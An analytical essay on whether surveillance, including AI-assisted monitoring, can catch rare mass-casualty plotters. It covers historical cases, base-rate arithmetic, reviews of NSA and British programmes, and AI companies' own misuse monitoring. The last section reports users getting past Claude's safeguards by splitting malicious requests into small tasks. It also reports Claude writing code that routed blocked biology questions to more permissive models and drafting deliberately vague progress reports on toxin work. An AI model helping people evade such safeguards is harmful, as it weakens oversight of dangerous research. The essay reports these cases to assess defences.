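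But a biological attacker may have less reason to talk. More than half of the shooters had been suicidal, and some wanted fame. Peterson and colleagues suggest that leakage is often a cry for help. If so, people who plan patiently and don't want to be stopped should leak less. Somebody who needs many months of undisturbed work also has more to lose by revealing something than somebody who already has a gun.

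Much of a lone attacker's preparation would resemble lawful work. Biologists order the same materials for research, and security professionals search for the same software flaws. A cyber attacker may never need to visit the target or buy anything unusual. Novices who turned to an AI model instead of a teacher might leave their questions in a company's chat logs, but not if they ran an open-weight model on their own computer.

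### Kaczynski, Ivins and Aum Shinrikyo

Amodei cites several attackers as rare examples of people with both motive and ability. Three of them went undetected for years or until after they had killed. Their cases give some indication of what more surveillance might have changed.

Theodore Kaczynski killed three people and injured 23 with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995. For most of that time he lived alone in a cabin in Montana without electricity or a telephone. He left investigators little evidence until he demanded that newspapers publish his manifesto against industrial society. After *The Washington Post* printed it in September 1995, his brother David and David's wife, Linda Patrik, recognised the ideas and some of the phrasing as his, and the FBI arrested Kaczynski the following April.

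A language model today might identify Ted Kaczynski as the author of the Unabomber manifesto, but only if it had something else he had written. His family had old letters and an essay of his, but the FBI didn't know to look for them. Monitoring everyone's phones would have caught none of his conversations, although cameras and plate readers might have recorded some of his trips to mail the bombs.

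Bruce Ivins, who the FBI concluded was behind the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, was much less isolated. He worked at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, where growing anthrax was part of his job. In emails to a former colleague he described paranoid and delusional thoughts. A counsellor later said that in 2000 he had told her about a plan to poison a young woman. She said she had alerted the police, who told her they could do nothing without the woman's full name.

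This was typical leakage, and the person Ivins told took it seriously and reported it, but it concerned a different crime. Software reading his emails might have flagged him too. His colleagues could mistake his late nights in the laboratory for dedication, and after the attacks he helped the FBI analyse the anthrax. Investigators spent years pursuing another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and the government eventually paid him a settlement. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence against him.

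Aum Shinrikyo, a cult with thousands of members, left many more traces than a lone attacker would. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from the roof of its building in Tokyo. The strain was a harmless one used in vaccines, and the neighbours complained only about the smell. In June 1994 its members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. The police at first suspected a local man, Yoshiyuki Kono, whose wife was among the victims.

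Soon afterwards, people living near the cult's compound at the foot of Mount Fuji complained of fumes, and the police found chemical traces of sarin production in the soil there. They were cautious about moving against a religious organisation and took until March 1995 to prepare a raid, which they planned for 22 March. The cult learned that it was coming and attacked the Tokyo subway on 20 March.

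## How many innocent people a search for rare attackers would flag

The number of innocent people a screening system flags for each attacker it flags depends on the base rate (the share of the population that intends to attack), the sensitivity (the share of attackers that the system flags) and the false positive rate (the share of innocent people that it flags). Nobody knows these values for people planning mass destruction, so all the inputs in the worked examples are illustrative.

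### The base-rate problem

Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate. In a population of *N* people, the system flags *sbN* plotters and *f*(1 − *b*)*N* innocent people. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged person is a plotter, which is the number of flagged plotters divided by the number of all flagged people:

*P(plotter | flagged) = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))*

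The number of innocent people flagged for each plotter is *f*(1 − *b*)/*sb*. When plotters are very rare, this is almost exactly *f*/*sb*.

Suppose a country has 250 million adults, of whom 250 are plotters. This one-in-a-million share matches Bostrom's guess about the apocalyptic residual. With a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the system flags 225 plotters and about 250,000 innocent people, or some 1,100 for each plotter it flags. A flagged person has a 0.09 per cent chance of being a plotter.

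A supplier could truthfully call this system 99.9 per cent accurate, because it classifies that share of people correctly. A system that never flagged anybody would be even more accurate, since it would misclassify only the 250 attackers among 250 million people.

Real base rates can be much lower. *The Implication of Terrorism's Extremely Low Base Rate* (Sageman, 2021) estimates that about 3 in every 100 million people in Western countries become jihadist terrorists each year. At that rate, the same system would flag about 37,000 innocent people for each terrorist.

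A false positive rate also means little without a stated time period. If the system reassessed everybody daily, with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each innocent person each time, it would flag about 31 per cent of innocent people at least once in a year. The real figure would probably be lower, because a system tends to make the same mistake about the same person.

### More data, more coincidences

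Collecting more data on each person can make false alarms more common. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that compares everyone with 1,000 indicators, such as having been near a crime scene. An innocent person matches each indicator by chance 0.5 per cent of the time, and so matches five on average. The probability of matching 15 particular indicators is practically zero, but a system that flags anybody who matches *any* 15 would flag about 226 innocent people per million.

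If the agency doubled the number of indicators and still flagged people at 15 matches, it would flag about 8 per cent of innocent people. Raising the threshold to 30 would reduce this to fewer than one in a million, but the agency would then miss plotters who matched fewer than 30 indicators. The calculation assumes that matches are independent. Somebody who lives beside a suspicious address may match many indicators at once, which makes false alarms more common.

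People whom the authorities watch more closely match more indicators. In another of Pollanen's examples, two neighbourhoods have 100,000 residents each, and residents of the second are four times as likely to match any given indicator. The system flags about 1,400 innocent people in the first neighbourhood and 32,300 in the second.

Pollanen concludes that such systems inevitably fail as data accumulate, but he counts a system as unreliable once it is nearly certain to flag at least one innocent person. No police force meets that standard. He also does not model how many real plotters the system would catch.

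### Jailing a hundred innocent people per plotter

Bostrom suggests that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter if this would prevent another attack. He is predicting public opinion, not recommending the policy, and he gives no evidence for the prediction.

To reach that ratio in the example above, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009 per cent (100 × 0.9 × 0.000001), one-eleventh of the assumed rate. The government would then jail 22,500 innocent people and 225 plotters, while 25 plotters stayed free.

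Bostrom also mentions a policy of locking up anyone with a greater than 1 per cent probability of attempting to destroy a city. Criminal courts traditionally put more weight on avoiding wrongful convictions. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, an article on forensic evidence, discusses the saying attributed to William Blackstone that it is better for ten guilty men to go free than for one innocent man to be convicted. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91 per cent. A threshold of 1 per cent makes sense only if leaving a plotter free is at least 99 times as bad as jailing an innocent person.

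If an attacker might kill a million people, counting lives alone could justify a threshold far below 1 per cent. The legal scholar E. K. Cheng therefore argues that courts should also keep the risk of a false conviction acceptably low. Under the hundred-to-one policy, the average innocent adult would have about a 1 in 11,000 chance of going to jail, which many frightened people might accept. The risk would be much higher for people who live in closely watched neighbourhoods or have unusual interests.

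Some evidence of how many false flags the public would tolerate comes from a much milder case, the screening of air passengers. In *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025) asked 1,550 Finns to choose between catching more criminals and protecting innocent passengers' privacy. They estimate that people would accept about 26 wrongly flagged passengers in every 200. The number of real criminals in the scenario, from none to four, made no detectable difference to the answers, so respondents do not seem to have been thinking about a ratio of innocent people to criminals.

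The passengers in the survey faced police checks rather than jail, and Finns have unusually high trust in the police. The result is therefore weak evidence about Bostrom's prediction, though it suggests that people will tolerate many mistakes when the consequences are mild and mostly affect others. Bostrom mentions milder measures, such as denying people who are only weakly suspected access to dangerous equipment, or making only people on a watchlist wear his "freedom tags".

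Both Ćirković and Sageman warn that mass jailing could also radicalise people. In an example quoted by The Intercept (2017), Sageman imagines Western police applying a profile with a 1 per cent error rate to 25 million Muslims. They would catch all 22 terrorists who emerge in a year, but jail 250,000 people by mistake. If one in a thousand of those wrongly jailed became a terrorist, there would be 250 new terrorists, more than ten times as many as the police had caught.

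### Adding a second check

An agency can reduce false alarms by checking flagged people again. Suppose a second check correctly flags 90 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent people, and its errors are independent of the first check's. A third check works equally well.

| Number of checks that must all flag a person | Plotters flagged | Plotters missed | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter |
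|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 225 | 25 | 250,000 | 1,100 |
| Two | 202 or 203 | 47 or 48 | 2,500 | 12 |
| Three | 182 | 68 | 25 | 0.1 |

Cheap AI makes this practical. Spending ten hours on each person flagged by the first check would take about 1,250 agents working full time for a year. At the prices given earlier, a large model could reread a year of those people's messages for about $18 million. That would leave only about 2,700 people to investigate, which would take 14 agents.

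But the more checks that must flag someone before the agency investigates, the more plotters it will miss. The agency could instead run both checks on everybody and investigate anyone flagged by *either*. It would then miss only two or three plotters, but it would flag about 2.75 million innocent people, or 11,000 for each plotter.

### When checks make the same mistakes

The second check achieves these results only if it wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the innocent people *whom the first check has already flagged*. That is harder than wrongly flagging only 1 per cent of the general population, because these people have already looked suspicious once. A novelist who researches bombings will look suspicious to any model that reads the same messages. If a file contains a stranger's records by mistake, those records will mislead the second model too.

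Suppose one in ten of the innocent people flagged by the first check have data that look just like a plotter's, so every further check flags them too. Two checks then leave about 27,250 innocent people, or 135 for each plotter instead of 12. A third check raises the ratio slightly, to 137, because it clears few of the remaining innocent people and misses another 20 plotters.

*Extreme Rare Events Identification Through Jaynes Inferential Approach* compares this kind of problem to looking for a bamboo knitting needle in a stack of bamboo shoots. Anomaly detection software works best when the target stands out, but a careful plotter may look like everyone else.

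Checks can also miss the same people. A plotter who never writes anything revealing will get past any number of models that read messages. If all the checks use the same source, flagging everyone who fails at least one of them will catch few more plotters than a single check would.

Checks that use different kinds of information would make more independent errors. After a model has read someone's messages, an investigator might examine their purchases or talk to their relatives. This is more intrusive and takes more human work, which reduces the savings from using AI. Bostrom suggests in a note that 100 randomly chosen citizens could watch an anonymised recording and vote on whether to investigate. Their votes might correct one officer's poor judgement, but a misleading recording could mislead most of them.

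### What preventing a catastrophe would require

Suppose there are eight attempts at mass destruction a year, and each succeeds unless the authorities stop it. If they stop each attempt with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance that they stop all 80 attempts in ten years is *r*⁸⁰. For the chance of any success to be below 10 per cent, *r*⁸⁰ must be above 0.9, so *r* must be above 0.9^(1/80), or about 99.87 per cent.

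| Share of attempts stopped | Chance of at least one success in ten years |
|---|---|
| 81% (the sensitivity of two checks that must agree) | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 99.98% |
| 99% | 55% |
| 99.87% | 10% |

Even these figures assume that the police reach every flagged plotter in time.

Three independent checks with a sensitivity of 90 per cent each would catch 99.9 per cent of plotters if the agency acted on a flag from any of them. If each had a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, together they would flag about 750,000 innocent people, or 3,000 for each plotter. Investigators would then have to find the 250 plotters among everyone flagged, while clearing almost no plotters by mistake. An agency that wants to prevent every catastrophe therefore can't use the method that reduced the ratio to 12 innocent people per plotter.

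The share of attempts that the authorities would have to stop depends heavily on how many there are and how many would fail anyway. With one attempt a year, they would have to stop about 98.95 per cent. With eight attempts a year, of which nine in ten would fail without intervention, they would have to stop 98.7 per cent. If 99 in 100 would fail, stopping about 87 per cent would be enough. Surveillance could therefore be much less reliable and still be sufficient if other defences made almost all attempts fail.

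Stopping 90 per cent of attacks would save many lives if each attack killed thousands of people. A society needs near-perfect prevention when it could not survive even one successful attack, which is why Bostrom asks for prevention with "extremely high reliability".

### The dispute over predictive data mining

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government became interested in finding terrorists through data mining, or searching large datasets for patterns that could predict behaviour. IBM engineer Jeff Jonas and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006) that this would fail.

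Jonas and Harper pointed out that companies can learn from millions of purchases and thousands of known cases of credit card fraud a year, whereas major terrorist attacks happen only once or twice every few years and differ from one another. Searching for unusual behaviour instead might be worse than searching at random, because terrorists could try to act normally. Even with all their data, companies usually get no response from over 90 per cent of the people they target with advertisements. An unnecessary terrorism investigation costs much more than an unwanted advertisement, which costs perhaps a dollar. Jonas and Harper also cited a calculation that a 99 per cent accurate search for the 19 September 11 hijackers would have flagged about 3 million Americans.

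They also described a real attempt. Soon after the attacks, Hank Asher, who owned a data company called Seisint, searched its records using criteria that included ethnicity and religion. He produced a list of the 1,200 people he considered the biggest threats, five of whom were hijackers. That is 239 other people for each hijacker, far fewer than the 1,100 in the example above. But Asher already knew who had carried out the attacks and how, and his list still missed 14 of the 19 hijackers.

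Jonas and Harper recommended following leads from known suspects. In August 2001 the FBI was already looking for two of the future hijackers, who had used their real names to get driving licences and open bank accounts. Several hijackers shared addresses, phone numbers or a credit card, so finding one could have led to others. The argument is strong for a group of 19 people, but a lone actor has no accomplices who could lead investigators to him.

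Kim Taipale, who ran a research centre on technology and security policy, discussed this problem in his Senate testimony, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (Taipale, 2007). He accepted that a single search for attackers this rare would mostly flag innocent people. In his example, a 99.9 per cent accurate search for 3,000 plotters among 300 million Americans flags 2,997 plotters and 299,997 innocent people. But he thought real systems could do much better.

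Taipale proposed looking for the steps that come before an attack, such as identity theft, money transfers and buying weapons. These steps are common enough for software to learn to detect, and a system could combine several models that each detect one of them.

This helps most when an attack requires an act that few other people perform. Suppose 100,000 people buy a certain kind of laboratory equipment and 50 of them are plotters. The base rate among buyers is 1 in 2,000, and the first check from the worked example would flag 45 plotters and about 100 innocent people, roughly two for each plotter. But it would miss the 200 plotters who needed no such equipment. If the act is as common as searching for software flaws, the base rate hardly rises.

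Harper (2007) objected at the same hearing that data mining would lead to investigations of law-abiding people for lawful behaviour. Searching only for crimes would partly answer this objection, but it would miss many preparations for a biological attack because they are legal.

**Using flags only to direct further checks.** Taipale wanted flags to lead to more investigation, never directly to punishment. Each stage would examine only the people the previous stage had flagged, and investigators would follow the connections of confirmed plotters to find others the earlier stages had missed. He cited research in which this approach greatly reduced false alarms and missed almost nobody, but he acknowledged it needed testing in real systems.

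Much of the promise depends on those connections between plotters. Taipale assumed that attacks large enough to threaten a nation, including biological ones, would generally still require an organisation. If AI lets one person carry out such an attack alone, investigators can no longer find a plotter they missed by tracing links from accomplices.

Further checks also do less harm to innocent people than jail does, but they still do some. EU law already requires a person to review every automated match in airline passenger data before the police act on it. Wernick and colleagues cite an estimate that this screening would produce 500,000 false positives a year if it were 99.9 per cent accurate. Nobody outside the system can check the estimate, because governments don't have to publish the error rates.

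Concentrating checks on people with the highest risk scores can also waste effort. Press's *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* considers a population of *N* people with one wrongdoer. If person *i* is the wrongdoer with probability *pᵢ*, and each check falls on them with probability *qᵢ*, finding the wrongdoer takes an average of Σ *pᵢ*/*qᵢ* checks. Checking people in proportion to their risk (*qᵢ* = *pᵢ*) takes *N* checks on average, the same as choosing people at random, because officers keep checking the same high-risk innocents. The best method is to check people in proportion to the square root of their risk, so someone 100 times as risky gets 10 times as many checks.

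This result applies to places like airports, where officers may not know whom their colleagues have already checked. An agency with a database could check each person in it once. But people's intentions change, so it would eventually have to check everyone again.

Taipale suggested making up for the shortage of examples by studying past attacks, extremists' online training material and the work of red teams (experts who plan imaginary attacks as a terrorist might). Foiled and abandoned plots would provide more examples. He also argued that terrorists who try to avoid detection may give themselves away, as drivers did when they turned off to avoid British roadblocks during the conflict with the IRA.

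Near misses can reveal particular weaknesses, such as a supplier that never checks its customers. But they over-represent plotters who told someone about their plans, so a system that learns from them will mainly get better at finding that kind of plotter. Looking for people who try to avoid surveillance has the same base-rate problem, because millions of harmless people use encrypted messages or leave their phones at home.

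Near misses are also far too rare to show that a system is reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe. To be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 99.87 per cent of plotters, an agency would have to see it catch about 2,300 in a row, which would take more than 280 years at eight attempts a year.

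## Whether mass surveillance has stopped attacks

All these calculations rest on guesses about how well surveillance finds plotters. But governments have run large surveillance programmes for decades, and a few reviewers with access to secret files have checked what some of those programmes achieved.

### Collecting everyone's phone records

Between 2001 and 2015 the NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. If analysts had reasonable grounds to link a number to terrorism, they could look up everyone it had been in contact with, then those people's contacts, and at one time the contacts of those contacts.

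After the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, officials defended the agency's surveillance by citing how many threats or attacks they said it had stopped. *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* (Bergen, Sterman and colleagues, 2014) quotes President Obama as saying that it had averted at least 50 threats. Mike Rogers, who chaired the House intelligence committee, said it had stopped terrorist attacks 54 times.

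The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent US agency whose members can read classified files, examined the 54 cases behind these claims. It found that only 12 involved the phone records, and that the records had not directly helped to discover or disrupt any plot. In most of the 12, the records added details about known suspects or showed that a foreign plot had no American connection. In one, they arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect.

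The one suspect was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabaab and was not planning an attack. Officials argued that bulk records saved time, but Bergen and colleagues found that the FBI waited two months after the NSA's tip before monitoring his calls.

PCLOB accepted that intelligence can be useful without being the decisive clue, so it also asked whether investigators could have learned the same things by requesting the records of particular suspects. It found little evidence that they could not have.

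A narrower programme replaced bulk collection in 2015. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA obtained those of suspects and their contacts. The NSA still collected 434 million records in 2018, covering more than 19 million phone numbers, according to PCLOB. According to Setzer's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* (2020), the programme produced 15 intelligence reports in about four years, only two of which gave the FBI information it did not already have. One led the FBI to vet somebody and take no further action, and the other led to a foreign intelligence investigation. The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019.

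### Intercepting chosen targets

Surveillance under Section 702, which targets specific foreigners abroad, has a much better record. In 2014 PCLOB reviewed about 50 counterterrorism cases in which this surveillance had played a part. In about 30 of them, an intercepted message was the first clue to an unknown plot or terrorist. In about 20, the surveillance supported an existing investigation. The cases led to well over 100 arrests, mostly in other countries.

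In the best-known case, in September 2009, the NSA was monitoring the email address of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when somebody in the US wrote to ask urgently how to mix the ingredients of an explosive. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him to New York, where he and others planned to bomb the subway within days. PCLOB thought the plot might have succeeded without the intercepted emails. Bergen and colleagues think officials exaggerated the NSA's role, but they also think Section 702 probably contributed to some cases.

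There is less evidence that the FBI's searches of the intercepted messages for information about Americans have been useful. PCLOB found little justification for the value of close to 5 million such searches between 2019 and 2022, according to passages from its 2023 report quoted by the Brennan Center. The government could not name one criminal prosecution that resulted from them. The board did see value in searches that helped the FBI warn victims of foreign hackers.

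More recent claims are harder to assess. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) credits the programme with helping to stop an attack on a concert in Europe. It also describes an American who had chosen infrastructure sites to attack. The FBI stopped him in 2023, less than a month after first identifying him. But the intelligence agencies supplied these examples, and the published accounts are too short to show what would have happened without the programme. The board had only one member left, so its staff issued the report without a full-board vote. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports the resulting doubts about the board's independence.

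The staff report also notes that 63 per cent of articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 drew on Section 702, but this figure shows how much the government uses the programme rather than how many attacks it prevents.

### Britain's bulk powers

The strongest evidence in favour of bulk collection comes from Britain. Anderson (2016), the country's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, assessed four bulk powers for the government in *Report of the Bulk Powers Review*. He and his team studied about 60 cases, read internal documents and questioned about 85 intelligence officials, asking among other things whether other methods would have worked. He found a proven operational case for intercepting communications and collecting communications records in bulk, and for holding large datasets about people. He found that the case for hacking devices in bulk was not yet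 proven.

Anderson accepted PCLOB's verdict on American phone records but gave several reasons why it did not apply to Britain. The British power could cover emails, texts and locations as well as calls. Press reports suggested that the NSA had been getting only 20 to 30 per cent of American call data. The NSA had looked up about 300 numbers in 2012, whereas MI5 made 20,042 applications to use its bulk records in 2015. A programme that analysts rarely consult has few chances to produce useful results, though heavy use does not prove that the records were valuable.

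He also showed that the label "bulk" can mislead. In one form of British bulk interception, computers scan the traffic on a cable for the addresses of known targets, much as happens under Section 702. The better distinction is between searches that start from a known person and searches that try to discover an unknown one. By that distinction, some of the British successes are further evidence for following known targets.

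The civil liberties group Liberty (2021) objects that the review never tested whether the powers were necessary, and that requiring security clearance favoured reviewers with ties to the state. Anderson did consider alternatives, and concluded that they were often slower, more dangerous or more intrusive. But the agencies chose the cases and employed the witnesses, so the evidence can show that the powers sometimes helped, but not how often they failed.

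### How investigations began

Bergen and colleagues used public records to find out what had started each investigation into 225 people linked to or inspired by al-Qaeda or similar groups. US authorities had charged these people with terrorism offences since the September 11 attacks, except for those who had died before being charged.

| What started the investigation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
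| Tip from family or community | 40 | 17.8% |
| Informant | 36 | 16.0% |
| Someone else's report of suspicious activity | 19 | 8.4% |
| Intelligence from the CIA, FBI or others, but not the NSA | 18 | 8.0% |
| Routine police work | 12 | 5.3% |
| The extremist's own public statements | 9 | 4.0% |
| NSA: Section 702 | 10 | 4.4% |
| NSA: bulk phone records | 4 | 1.8% |
| NSA: legal authority unknown | 3 | 1.3% |
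| Nothing, until a violent incident | 12 | 5.3% |
| Unclear | 62 | 27.6% |

The four people in the phone-records row are Moalin and three others in the same case. Excluding the last two rows, NSA surveillance started 17 of 151 investigations (11 per cent). In 68 (45 per cent), somebody had reported something they had noticed, or the extremist had spoken openly, which fits the finding that many attackers reveal their plans.

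If the NSA had secretly started all 62 of the unclear cases, its share of the 225 would rise to 35 per cent. Bergen and colleagues acknowledge that the government has sometimes hidden how a case began, but they doubt it would have concealed major successes while struggling to defend the programmes.

Bergen and colleagues' low figure for Section 702 is compatible with PCLOB's favourable one because they studied American cases, while about 40 of PCLOB's cases involved only people and plots in other countries.

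### Attackers the authorities already knew

Bergen and colleagues conclude that American officials needed to understand and share the information they already had, rather than collect vast amounts more. For example, officials already had information about two of the September 11 hijackers and about David Headley, a Chicago man who helped plan the 2008 attacks in Mumbai. Two of Headley's wives had warned US officials about him.

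Later attacks show how differently such failures can arise.

| Attack | What the authorities had | What was mainly missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood, Texas, 2009 (13 killed) | The gunman's emails to an extremist preacher | Attention and judgement: nobody linked his later emails to the earlier ones, or interviewed him |
| Boston Marathon, 2013 (3 killed) | A Russian warning about one of the bombers | Evidence: the FBI looked into him, found no link to terrorism and closed the case |
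| Orlando nightclub, 2016 (49 killed) | Two FBI inquiries into the gunman, one lasting ten months | Grounds to act |
| Manchester Arena, 2017 (22 killed) | Intelligence about the bomber | Judgement and speed: an MI5 officer did not report a concern promptly |
| London Bridge, 2017 (8 killed) | An open MI5 investigation into the ringleader | Staff, who had twice suspended the investigation to work on others, and evidence of the plot |
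| Parkland school, Florida, 2018 (17 killed) | A caller's warning to the FBI that the gunman might attack a school | Attention: staff never passed the warning to the local office |

These cases cannot show what share of attacks happen because the authorities lacked data, paid too little attention or had no legal grounds to act. Official inquiries focus most on attacks where the authorities had some warning, so a list of well-known failures leaves out most attackers whom nobody had noticed. The man who killed 58 people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017 was unknown to the FBI and left no clear statement of his intentions.

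AI could have linked the Fort Hood gunman's emails or sent the Parkland warning to the right office. It would have been less useful in Orlando, where FBI agents had already investigated the gunman for ten months without finding enough to charge him.

AI could also recheck people whose cases the authorities have closed. In 2017 MI5 had about 20,000 such people on its books, including the Manchester bomber, and about 3,000 under active investigation. A large model could read one person's messages for $73 a year, as calculated earlier, so covering all 20,000 would cost less than $1.5 million a year. A check with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent would wrongly flag about 20 of them, few enough for investigators to examine each one. MI5 would still need legal authority to obtain the messages, and many of the people had done nothing wrong.

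### Cameras and predictive policing

Researchers have measured the effect of surveillance on ordinary crime much more rigorously than its effect on terrorism, because they can compare places with and without surveillance. *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention*, a meta-analysis led by the criminologist Eric Piza, found that cameras reduced crime modestly, and most consistently in car parks. The average reduction was 13 per cent across 76 studies, according to Security World Market's *CCTV can be effective in more settings than previously thought*. Campbell Collaboration's *Closed circuit television (CCTV) as a crime prevention tool* (2024), which summarises 44 evaluations, reports a modest effect on property crime and none on violent crime.

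Piza and colleagues also found larger effects where staff actively monitored the cameras. This suggests that AI could make cameras more effective, since it can monitor all of them at once. But the staff in those schemes could often send police to the scene, and an alert achieves little if nobody responds. Cameras also work partly by making thieves afraid of getting caught. That fear is unlikely to deter someone who expects to die in the attack, although footage may help the police catch surviving attackers before they strike again.

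Predictive policing uses software to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. A trial in Los Angeles found that patrols directed by the software's forecasts reduced crime by about 7 per cent. The researchers included founders of the company selling the software. A RAND experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no significant effect on property crime.

Chicago's police tried to predict which individuals were at high risk of involvement in gun violence, which is closer to the search for lone attackers. In 2013 they drew up a list of 426 people. RAND researchers found that people on the list were no less likely to become victims than similar people who were not on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The police had received little guidance on how to use the list, and may have used it to find suspects after a shooting. These trials used much older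 software than today's AI, so they are weak evidence about how well current models predict, but police with better predictions would still have to decide what to do with them.

### Secret successes and attacks that never happened

Agencies often keep their successes secret to protect their methods, so the public record could make surveillance look less useful than it is. They also have a reason to exaggerate its usefulness, because they want to keep their powers and budgets. The PCLOB and Anderson reviewers saw classified material, which reduces the problem of secrecy. Their reviews help less with exaggeration, since the agencies still supplied most of that material.

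PCLOB's 2014 reports are persuasive partly because the same board examined both programmes within a few months. It praised Section 702 but rejected the claims about phone records, so neither hostility to surveillance nor deference to the agencies easily explains its conclusions.

Reviewers cannot count the people whom surveillance discouraged from plotting attacks. Somebody who avoids phones and email for fear of interception may take longer to find accomplices, or may give up. A programme could therefore help even if it never catches anybody, but its supporters cannot claim this benefit without some sign that would-be attackers changed their behaviour.

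### What cheap analysis could change

The best-supported use of surveillance is to find other suspects through a known one, and AI should make this more effective. The NSA targeted about 350,000 foreigners under Section 702 in 2025, far more than its analysts could follow closely on their own. Software that translates, summarises and links their messages could find connections that tired or busy analysts miss. Investigators would still have to act on those connections, and faster analysis would not guarantee that they act quickly, as the two-month delay in the Moalin case shows.

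There is much less evidence about using AI to find unknown plotters by reading everyone's messages, and no published evaluation of a real programme shows how many it would catch. The failure of the phone-records programme does not show that this would fail too, because the NSA had no record of what people said and looked up only a few hundred numbers a year. A model that read the messages themselves would have far more information, but it would also produce the false alarms described earlier.

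The record also does not show anything close to the reliability needed to prevent a catastrophe. In the study by Bergen and colleagues, 12 of the 225 people (5.3 per cent) were involved in violence before the authorities stopped them. Some of the others had only raised money, so the share of actual attackers who got through was probably higher. In the earlier example with eight attempts at mass destruction a year, the authorities would have to stop all but about 0.13 per cent of them.

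No surveillance programme is publicly known to have faced an AI-assisted plot to kill large numbers of people. A plotter who got advice from an open-weight model would not need to send an email like the one that exposed Zazi.

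## How AI companies monitor their own users

Najibullah Zazi emailed an al-Qaeda courier with a question about explosives. Someone with the same question now might ask a chatbot instead. If the chatbot runs on its maker's servers, the company receives the question and can refuse to answer, close the account or call the police. The company that could give an attacker expert help is therefore also one of the first to learn that somebody wants it. No company can see questions put to an open-weight model running on the user's own computer.

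### From a typed request to a call to the police

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can trick any model into breaking its rules. So since mid-2025, Anthropic has also run a separate classifier that detects and blocks answers related to biological weapons. A classifier can check the user's request, the model's answer or both. Checking the answer helps when a harmless-looking request would lead the model to write something dangerous.

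Amodei writes that in some models these classifiers account for close to 5 per cent of the total cost of running the model. The company already has its users' conversations in readable form, sorted by account, whereas a government that wanted to check them would first have to obtain them and work out who wrote them. Amodei worries that competitors will remove their classifiers to save money, since nothing requires companies to keep them. He favours starting with transparency rules, and thinks the time for a specific law on biological risks may be near.

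A single message often reveals little, so companies also look for patterns across an account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from someone building spying software, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. A company has to store conversations for a while to notice such a pattern, which conflicts with the promise some services make to business customers to store nothing.

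According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), when the company's software flags a conversation, a trained reviewer reads it in context and may dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on. Banned users can appeal. A small number of cases get a more thorough investigation using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. The company notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

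### The scientists who used Claude

Anthropic's report, published in September 2026, describes five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development. Anthropic believes no other company had publicly shared such evidence from its own platform.

| What the user was working on | What the classifier did | How far the work got with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| A grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Blocked the requests | Claude later helped edit research papers and other output from the project |
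| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Blocked such work on stronger models | Weeks of help from Anthropic's weakest models |
| A grant application on how relatives of the smallpox virus evade immunity | Allowed it, because the project aimed to weaken the virus | Claude drafted the whole application in about an hour |
| A collection of venom toxins, and software to optimise them | Allowed most of it | Claude helped build both |
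| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Allowed most of it | Claude helped with the research and with deliberately vague progress reports |

The first case began in May 2026, when the classifier blocked the grant application. Anthropic investigated further because the research was to take place at a military institute. It found that the request had come from a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform hid where its users were and used a service that did not retain their conversations.

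Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the network, and informed other AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days. The platform then began to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models, using code that Claude had largely written. The developer had presented the task as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. Research into what makes a virus dangerous can lead to a vaccine as well as a weapon, and the scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic points out that the Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. The company withheld the names of the institutions and countries to protect the scientists, which prevents outsiders from checking its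 judgement.

Anthropic's classifier let most of the work through in three of the five cases, so headlines such as CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* make the monitoring sound more effective than it was. Anthropic says the classifier let the toxin work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic banned the users in both toxin cases for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude, so a scientist doing the same work in a permitted country might have kept their account.

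The bird flu case is more encouraging. The classifiers blocked such work on the stronger models, so the researcher had to use weak ones, which Anthropic estimates gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and planning.

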